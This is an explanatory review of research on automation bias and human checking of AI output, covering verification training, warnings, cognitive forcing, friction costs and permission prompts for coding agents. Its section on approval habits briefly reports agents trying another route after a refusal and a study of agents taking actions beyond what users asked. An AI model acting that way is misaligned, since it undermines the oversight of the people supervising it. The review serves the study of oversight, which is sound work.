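By contrast, the open-source project curl, which makes widely used data-transfer software, paid people who reported security flaws but charged them nothing for false reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in January 2026 that the payments would end that month, after volunteers had spent a lot of time on worthless reports, many of them written with AI. He said that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

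In the accept-or-solve model, this is a reward with no penalty. If reporting a real flaw earns $500 and an unchecked AI report has a 5% chance of being right, sending the report is worth $25 on average. Someone who can generate a report in a few minutes therefore has good reason to send many without checking any. If the sender had to pay a $50 deposit and lost it when the report was wrong, sending an unchecked report would cost them $22.50 on average. Ending the rewards removes the financial reason to send bad reports, but it also makes people less likely to look for real flaws if they do it for the money.

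### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

A doctor's mistakes can lead to a malpractice claim in which the AI's advice may become evidence. There is still little case law on such disputes, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with an AI can make a doctor look worse.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the same mistake, more participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the problem than when it had missed it too: 72.9% versus 50.0% in the brain-bleed case, and 78.7% versus 63.5% in the cancer case.

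This gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI whatever its result. If it flags something they think is harmless, dismissing the warning is legally riskier than ordering another scan. If it flags nothing, they may feel safer not looking further. Bernstein and colleagues also found that telling participants how often the AI was wrong could make them more sympathetic to a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

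An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it less liable than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not reduce doctors' perceived liability in the same way.

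The participants in these studies read short descriptions of cases and judged them alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case. The studies show that doctors would have some reason to fear disagreeing with AI, but they didn't measure what doctors do, so they don't show how often this fear changes a diagnosis.

### The legal duty of human oversight

The EU's 2024 AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that make "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or lending, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and reject the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

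The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A common objection is that a named overseer may take the blame for errors without being able to prevent them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes this argument about similar rules for American public agencies. An official may be formally responsible but work under time pressure and productivity targets that discourage questioning the system. Spatola also describes his own research, in which AI that gave direct answers led people to rely on it more over time. They then became worse at noticing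 even obvious mistakes.

Suppose an official must approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. They have time to check 48, or 24%. Even if they find every error in those 48, they will catch only about a quarter of all the errors unless they can tell which cases to check. Neither training them about automation bias nor disciplining them for missed errors will give them more time.

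Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving targets suggested by an AI system. In their view, if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how to use it.

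The AI Act's requirement for "necessary support" could help, because support arguably includes enough time to do the job. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Regulators could ask organisations to report the time per case and the share of errors overseers catch, measured by planting errors as a test.

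## Which checking routines catch AI errors?

Time to check helps only if people use it in ways that reveal errors. An employer can tell people that the AI makes mistakes or instruct them to verify its output. It can also change the work so that people answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or weigh the evidence without a recommendation.

Both approaches have reduced overreliance in some experiments and failed in others. Even when overreliance fell, people sometimes also rejected correct advice more often, so their final decisions improved less than that fall would suggest.

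### Instructing people to verify

Skitka followed up the first flight-simulator experiment with one that compared several simple ways of getting people to check. In it, 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in two-person crews. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

The crews received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. The rest also had to verify every directive, and they learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half the crews in each group saw the word "Verify" with each directive.

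| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Learning about the errors does seem to work better than normal training, but its advantage over a plain order to verify could be due to chance. Skitka concluded that only learning about the errors helped, and that it worked better than either of the other kinds of training. The report gives an F statistic of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. But if each group had 32 crews, its averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8, which is weaker evidence. (The report may have printed the numerator instead of the full ratio.) Even so, differences this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

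Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a difference. Two people might notice more than one person would, but each might also try less hard because the other is there, and these effects could have cancelled out. The co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they weren't free to watch the instruments.

Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. An instruction to verify each directive doesn't help when no directive appears. Students who learned about omission errors knew to watch the instruments without being prompted, but missed as many events as the others.

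### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled the first 60 samples and got ten wrong. All ten errors were on samples with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

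In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The third experiment also included people who had no help from the AI.

| | Samples the AI mislabelled: share people got wrong | All 60 samples: share right | Same kind of sample, AI off: share wrong |
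|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 96.5% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 95.7% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 94.3% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warning | 17% | 95.9% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 94.1% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warning | 32% | 93.7% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 93.5% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: no AI | 4% | 96.8% | 6% |

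In the first two experiments, the warnings led people to follow fewer wrong labels while still accepting right ones, which raised their overall accuracy by about two percentage points. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but the difference in results between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" warnings could be due to chance.

The warning that helped in the second experiment made no clear difference in the third while the AI was on. An average of the two results, weighted toward the more precise one, suggests that the warning prevented about nine errors per 100 wrong labels, give or take seven. It probably helps a little, but an employer couldn't rely on it. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, the warning about dashboard errors also led people to check more without improving their choices.

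Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main problem. Unwarned participants in the third experiment estimated that 19.3% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, close to the true 16.7%. More than 80% of those with the AI said they had noticed errors, but they still got about a third of the mislabelled samples wrong. People without the AI got almost all of these samples right and did better overall.

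The AI's mistakes also affected people after it was switched off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants did clearly worse with the AI off than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, but this is uncertain because the warned and unwarned groups didn't clearly differ from each other.

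### Cognitive forcing

Doctors sometimes use routines that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted this idea to AI advice. The researchers suspected that explanations of the advice had failed to reduce overreliance because people didn't think about them, and that people would catch more errors if the software made them think.

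In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Three designs forced people to think:

- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
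- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

Some of the other participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence. The rest had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

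| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but people who saw no advice still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, because a loss on the meals the AI got right roughly cancelled the gain on those it got wrong. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that people were right on about 72% of the others with immediate advice and 67% with forcing.

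Results for the three designs did not clearly differ, so the experiment can't show whether asking, waiting or answering first works best. Each participant also judged only 12 meals with a given design, which is too few to get used to it.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for immediate advice). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Employers who choose software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore choose one that leads staff to accept more AI errors.

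Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. The full task required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the full task from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to about 6% among the others. The gains in picking the right ingredient were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points, so the difference in benefit may be fairly small, at least on this easier part of the task.

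### Does forcing work in other tasks?

Forcing worked less well for a more serious decision. In an experiment cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites a more promising result. People judged claims better when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation.

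The results with language models are mixed as well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time on the logic questions. Some participants saw it in its ordinary form, and others saw one of three altered versions:

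- a reminder to verify the information followed each piece of advice
- coloured highlights marked the words about which the model was least certain
- the advice gave the reasoning but left out the final answer

The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
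| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. It took the least effort to read, while the version that left out the answer made people spend much longer on the advice. Making people work harder is therefore not enough by itself. They may spend the effort working out what the AI means, or ignore its advice because using it is too much trouble.

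The balance between the two columns matters more when the AI is usually right. If the AI were right in three quarters of disagreements, people given ordinary advice would choose the better answer, their own or the AI's, about 61% of the time. Leaving out the answer would lower this to 59% and highlighting to about 55%, while the reminder would raise it to 67%.

But the reminder didn't clearly help with the estimates, and none of the versions clearly made people's final answers more accurate on either kind of question. On the logic questions, people were right only 36% of the time before seeing any advice, so those who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own. The favourable result for the reminder was also one of many comparisons and only just significant (p = 0.04). The students in Skitka's study saw a similar prompt with every directive and didn't benefit.

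In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied longer pieces of work. The 214 participants reviewed five AI-written drafts, such as a news summary and a set of meeting minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it. Before giving final feedback, one group answered a short quiz about what each step of the plan assumed. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

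Participants who took the quiz about assumptions missed fewer errors than those who considered changes to the plan. But neither exercise clearly reduced overreliance compared with no exercise, so the difference may have arisen because considering changes increased overreliance, not because the quiz reduced it.

But a second analysis, which accounted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to show that people who took the quiz gave less accurate feedback than those who did no exercise. It also shows people doing better on the drafts with errors, whereas the simple averages show them doing worse, so the analysis may have counted wrong feedback as right by mistake. If so, its results would favour the quiz over no exercise. Checking this would require reanalysing the data.

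People's opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. They rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but doing both did not clearly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition.

### Answering before seeing the AI

Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion is popular in medicine because an early suggestion can affect what an expert sees. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

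Radiologists who wrote down their own rating before seeing the AI's suggestion would at least notice when the two disagreed. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases with two possible answers, a doctor is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on the right answer in 72 cases, agree on the wrong one in two, and disagree in 26. Eight of the AI's ten errors are among the disagreements, so the doctor could catch most of the errors by concentrating on those 26 cases.

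With this routine, people can become too attached to their first answer. The AI is right in 18 of those 26 disagreements. If the doctor keeps their own answer in half of them, without being able to tell which ones the AI got right, they will be right in about 85 cases out of 100, fewer than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Almog's participants, who judged the blurred photographs before seeing the AI's answers, also lost accuracy by keeping their own answers too often.

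Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave their own first. In both groups, the AI then listed where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, and commented on each possible diagnosis.

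| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher than they did unaided, whether they saw the AI's analysis first or answered first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher than those who answered first (95% CI 1 to 16). Among those who answered first, after they saw the AI's analysis, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

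This might mean that physicians held on to their first answers. But the AI's advice was also less independent when it came second, because the physicians had already entered their own answers into the system. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. This makes the AI's advice less useful as a second opinion. An easy fix would be for the software to analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer and show its analysis afterwards.

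The trial doesn't give separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong, so it can't show which order catches more of the AI's errors. The AI scored well on the trial's cases, which favours whichever order makes physicians follow the AI more. With a weaker AI, the results might be reversed.

A language model in daily use at 16 Kenyan clinics had a more mixed effect. Clinicians there could amend their notes in response to the model's advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 2024 and found that the clinicians had changed nothing in 62% of them. The reviewers found a harmful recommendation from the model in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 records, the final notes fully dealt with a risk in the clinician's first version.

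Clinicians who wrote notes first still adopted dangerous advice from the model, but there was no comparison group to show whether they would have adopted more without writing notes. Their own notes also contained risks. A routine that made them reject all the model's advice would have avoided some harm, but they would also have lost the model's corrections to their notes.

Answering first also depends on people having their own judgement to record. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without reading a warning got 24% of the relevant answers wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. If people learn an AI's mistakes by working with it, their first answers will increasingly match its wrong ones, and the routine will catch fewer errors.

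### Weighing evidence without a recommendation

Software can also help people test their own ideas without recommending an answer, which researchers call hypothesis-driven support. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking tool did this when it showed only its evidence. Similarly, software could list the facts for and against each possible problem a pharmacist wants to consider, instead of telling the pharmacist to stop a prescription.

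Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this with ordinary recommendations. They asked 290 people to decide whether a given theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. Some worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. The help was a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or evidence and alternatives with no recommendation. Each participant did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

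Overall accuracy didn't clearly differ between the groups, although people spent longer on each puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation. Benk and Miller therefore looked at the kinds of mistakes people made. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

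c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of present themes that people reported, and F is the share of absent themes that they reported by mistake. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling present themes from absent ones, and a lower c means they need less evidence to report a theme.

All three kinds of recommendation lowered c, by 0.19 to 0.34, while support without a recommendation didn't clearly change it. No group had a clearly higher d′. Suppose someone reports 63% of the themes that are present and 25% of those that are absent. If c fell by 0.34 and d′ stayed the same, they could report 75% of those present and 37% of those absent. If half the puzzles contain the theme, they would be right 69% of the time before and after the change, but afterwards they would miss fewer themes and make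 more false reports.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, and it could matter in their example of a forensic analyst, where a false report might put an innocent person under suspicion. But it isn't necessarily bad. People without AI help seem to have been very cautious, with a c of about 1.16, where 0 means no leaning either way. The recommendations moved people closer to 0. In a cancer clinic, where a missed case can be worse than a false alarm, this might be an improvement.

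Participants who received support without a recommendation had no AI answer to wrongly accept, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of support helps people catch AI errors. It avoids overreliance in the narrow sense, but participants also lost the benefit of correct recommendations, and their overall accuracy was no better.

### Do the routines keep working?

People may get used to a routine and stop thinking about it, so an effect found in a short experiment could disappear at work. The table shows how much practice each participant had and whether researchers have tested a similar routine more than once.

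| Routine | Most practice for one person | Tested more than once? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the task | 60 samples with AI | Yes, with mixed results |
| Reminder with each piece of advice | Four simulated flights | Yes, with mixed results |
| Training about the kinds of error | Four simulated flights | Not in the same form |
| Asking for advice, answering first or waiting | 12 meals per design | Yes, with mixed results |
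| Questions about the AI's plan | Five drafts | No |
| Physician answers before the AI | Six cases in an hour | No |
| Evidence without a recommendation | 20 puzzles | Only in a different form, by Jain and colleagues |

No routine in the table has been shown to have a lasting benefit. None of the experiments followed people beyond a single session, and the Kenyan clinics used their system in real work but had no comparison group. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears with every answer, as they do with alarms that go off too often, but its participants saw the disclaimer only four times.

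Some evidence suggests that reliance on AI can grow even within one session. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy followed more of its wrong labels in the second half of the AI-assisted samples than in the first. Those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong were about as careful in both halves. In the third experiment, errors rose in both groups that used the AI, including the one that had read a warning.

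Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice may stay effective longer than warnings, because the software can withhold the advice every time. But a first answer is only useful if the person has thought about it, and people may put less thought into it as they come to expect the AI to be right.

An employer could test this by having some teams answer before they see the AI's advice and others see it immediately, planting errors in the advice for several months, and measuring how many each group catches. If reviewers usually caught 40% of errors, each group would need to see about 170 planted errors for a good chance of detecting a rise to 55%, and more if reviewers differed widely in skill. A group of twenty reviewers who each saw ten a month would reach that number in the first month. Comparing the first month with the fourth would show whether the benefit was fading.

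The AI may also change during that time. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used a single written case, and ChatGPT consistently gave similar advice in response to repeated requests up to August 2023. By May 2024, it sometimes responded to the same requests by recommending a heart test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. Employers would therefore need to repeat their test after a major update to the AI.

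## What does deliberate friction cost?

Checking routines take time and can push people towards the wrong choice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models.

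Half the workers only had to flag a wrong figure, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The accept-or-solve model predicts this, because the extra step makes rejecting advice more work. If typing a correction takes effort worth half a cent to the model's worker, the minimum reliability at which they accept advice falls from 68% to 60%. A wait before accepting has the opposite effect.

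### What the abstract leaves out

The workers who had to type a correction were also less likely to flag a figure that was right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups after Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026) mentions the accepted errors but not the drop in false alarms or the unchanged accuracy. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the typing step made the work worse.

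Whether the typing step raises or lowers accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right. With that mix, the false alarm rate has to fall by about 1.3 percentage points to make up for each extra percentage point of errors accepted. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, a fall of about 0.05 points would be enough. The typing step would then probably raise accuracy, although an employer might still dislike it if a missed error did far more harm than a false alarm.

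It isn't clear why false alarms fell. Some workers may have had a vague suspicion about a figure but accepted it because they had nothing better to type. Others may have looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. The second reason is a benefit of the extra step, but workers in the first case avoided a false alarm only because the AI happened to be right.

Adding friction to either accepting or rejecting advice makes the other choice more likely. Workplaces that make staff explain any disagreement with the software have added friction to rejecting its advice. That could help if staff reject too much good advice, but it will make overreliance worse. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the flagged ones, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who found it.

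### Who caught the errors, and which ones

Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, accepted errors or false alarms. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5p from it, on top of £1.95 for doing the task. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that workers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

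Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptical workers flagged more wrong figures, but also more right ones. Suspicion helped here because more than half of the figures were wrong, and a worker who flagged every figure would have scored 57%. With an AI that is usually right, the sceptics' false alarms could outnumber their extra catches, so this result isn't a good reason for employers to choose sceptical reviewers.

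Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules about which emissions to count. A pause might help someone notice a wrong digit, but it is much less likely to help someone who doesn't understand the rule. The workers spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they got right and the same on those they got wrong.

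### Time, effort and good advice rejected

Friction can take up all the time the AI saves. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six versions that added friction, and with no AI. One version rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, another blurred its response unless the person held down four keys at once, and a third answered only with questions.

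People took an average of 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word rule added the most time, 3.41 minutes. People took longer with all six versions than when they wrote without AI. All six also increased mental demand, effort and frustration compared with the ordinary chatbot.

Friction made people feel that the writing was more their own, and with most versions they remembered more of it afterwards. But both ownership and recall were higher when people wrote without AI. On average, they recalled 88% of what they had written alone and 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors. Each person also used each version only once, so they may have spent some of the extra time learning how it worked.

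Some people also put effort into getting around the friction. One participant met the 20-word rule by adding long strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. Chen and Gero suggest that friction helps when people put the added effort into the task, such as working out what to write, and gets in the way when they put it into managing the software.

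Greater mental effort can also reduce how much people get done, as happened with the targeted bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested. And people may reject good advice because using it is too much trouble. The highlighted words in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, for example, made people reject both right and wrong advice more often.

Users have found cognitive forcing more complex than immediate advice, and Ghosh and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the designs that most reduce overreliance often frustrate people. This matters most when people can switch the friction off, as they can with many AI coding agents.

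### Approving by habit

Coding agents are AI programs that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many ask for permission before each risky step. People approve nearly all of these requests, even though the added friction should make them more careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an early approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% in August 2026.

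A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic got better evidence by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

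Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and had less to lose from a bad command. Those who had already seen 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People may pay more attention to a plan because it comes up less often and contains more information about what the agent will do. But users may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

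Other studies describe the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make the requests go away. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Agents also tend to try another way to do the task after a refusal, so refusing may lead to more requests than approving does.

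Many people avoid the requests, and a check that is turned off can't protect them, even if it works well in experiments. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Habit may also affect slower and more thorough reviews. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more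 lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than a reasonable growth in trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers have less to say about a change they think is good, so the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved. The study didn't measure code quality directly. It shows that reviewers wrote less and may have checked less, but not that they missed more errors.

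Asking less often isn't enough to solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided whether to approve each action separately. Others first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something: always allow, never allow, or ask.

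The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent making the rules. People with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, while those asked to approve each action blocked about 60%. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. The two designs differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why people with fewer requests did worse.

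### When is friction worth it?

Suppose an employer adds a step that reviewers must complete before they can accept an AI's answer. The step prevents a loss only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer corrects an error that they would otherwise have missed. It takes time in every case, and it sometimes leads a reviewer to reject a right answer. It is therefore worth adding when

p·Δc·L > (1 − p)·Δf·M + t·w

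where

- p is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong
- Δc is how much the step raises the share of wrong answers that people correct
- L is the average cost of an error that gets past the reviewer
- Δf is how much the step lowers the follow rate, the share of right answers that people accept
- M is the average cost of rejecting a right answer
- t is the extra time the step takes per case
- w is the cost of the reviewer's time

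The left side is the average loss that the step prevents per case. The right side contains the average loss from good advice that people now reject and the value of the extra time.

This example assumes Δc is 0.22, about how much pay and feedback raised the override rate in the last of Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments. That experiment didn't test friction, but the cognitive forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment had an effect of similar size when the AI was wrong. The example also assumes that the step takes 30 seconds, the reviewer costs $40 an hour, and people reject no more good advice than before, so Δf is zero.

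Thirty seconds of the reviewer's time costs about 33 cents. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the step corrects an extra 0.05 × 0.22 = 0.011 errors per case, or about one in every 91 cases. The step therefore pays for itself only if a missed error costs at least $0.33/0.011, or about $30. If the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, that threshold rises to about $300.

The table shows the same calculation for other steps. It assumes they all have the same effect on errors, although a five-minute check should catch more than a five-second pause.

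| AI error rate | 5-second step | 30-second step | 5-minute step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.30 | $8 | $76 |
| 5% | $5 | $30 | $303 |
| 0.5% | $51 | $303 | $3,030 |

A pharmacy could easily justify the 30-second step even at the lowest error rate. If one missed error in 100 led to harm costing $100,000, the average missed error would cost at least $1,000. For an AI that drafts meeting minutes, where a typical mistake might cost $10 to fix, the same step would be worthwhile only if the AI was wrong in more than about 15% of cases.

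These figures are optimistic because they leave out habit and rejected advice. If reviewers got used to the step and its effect fell from 22 points to five, the break-even cost at a 5% error rate would rise from $30 to about $133.

Rejecting more good advice can do even more damage. Suppose rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, as it is if the employer cares only about accuracy. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the step then can't be worthwhile if it lowers the follow rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points, even if it takes no time. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but seems to have lowered it by about five when the AI was right. With effects that size, friction improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases, and in that experiment it was wrong in 25%.

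### Adding friction only where it matters

An employer can improve this balance by adding friction only to the cases where errors are most likely. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls this selective friction and describes a version in which people always see the AI's prediction, with a yellow flag if the AI is uncertain about it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best way to divide a fixed amount of time between cases is to give people as much as possible when the AI's confidence is low and as little as possible when it is high. This works only if extra time improves accuracy more in low-confidence cases than in high-confidence ones.

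Jain and colleagues' fact-checking data show how much time targeting could save. The AI got 236 of 1,918 sentences wrong, and 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences on which it was least consistent. The table gives estimates for applying the 30-second step to these sentences, again assuming that it corrects an extra 22% of errors and never makes people reject good advice.

| | All 1,918 sentences | Only the 280 uncertain ones |
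|---|---|---|
| Cost of the added time | $639 | $93 |
| Extra errors corrected | 52 | 24 |
| Net gain if a missed error costs $15 | $140 | $273 |
| Net gain if a missed error costs $40 | $1,437 | $883 |

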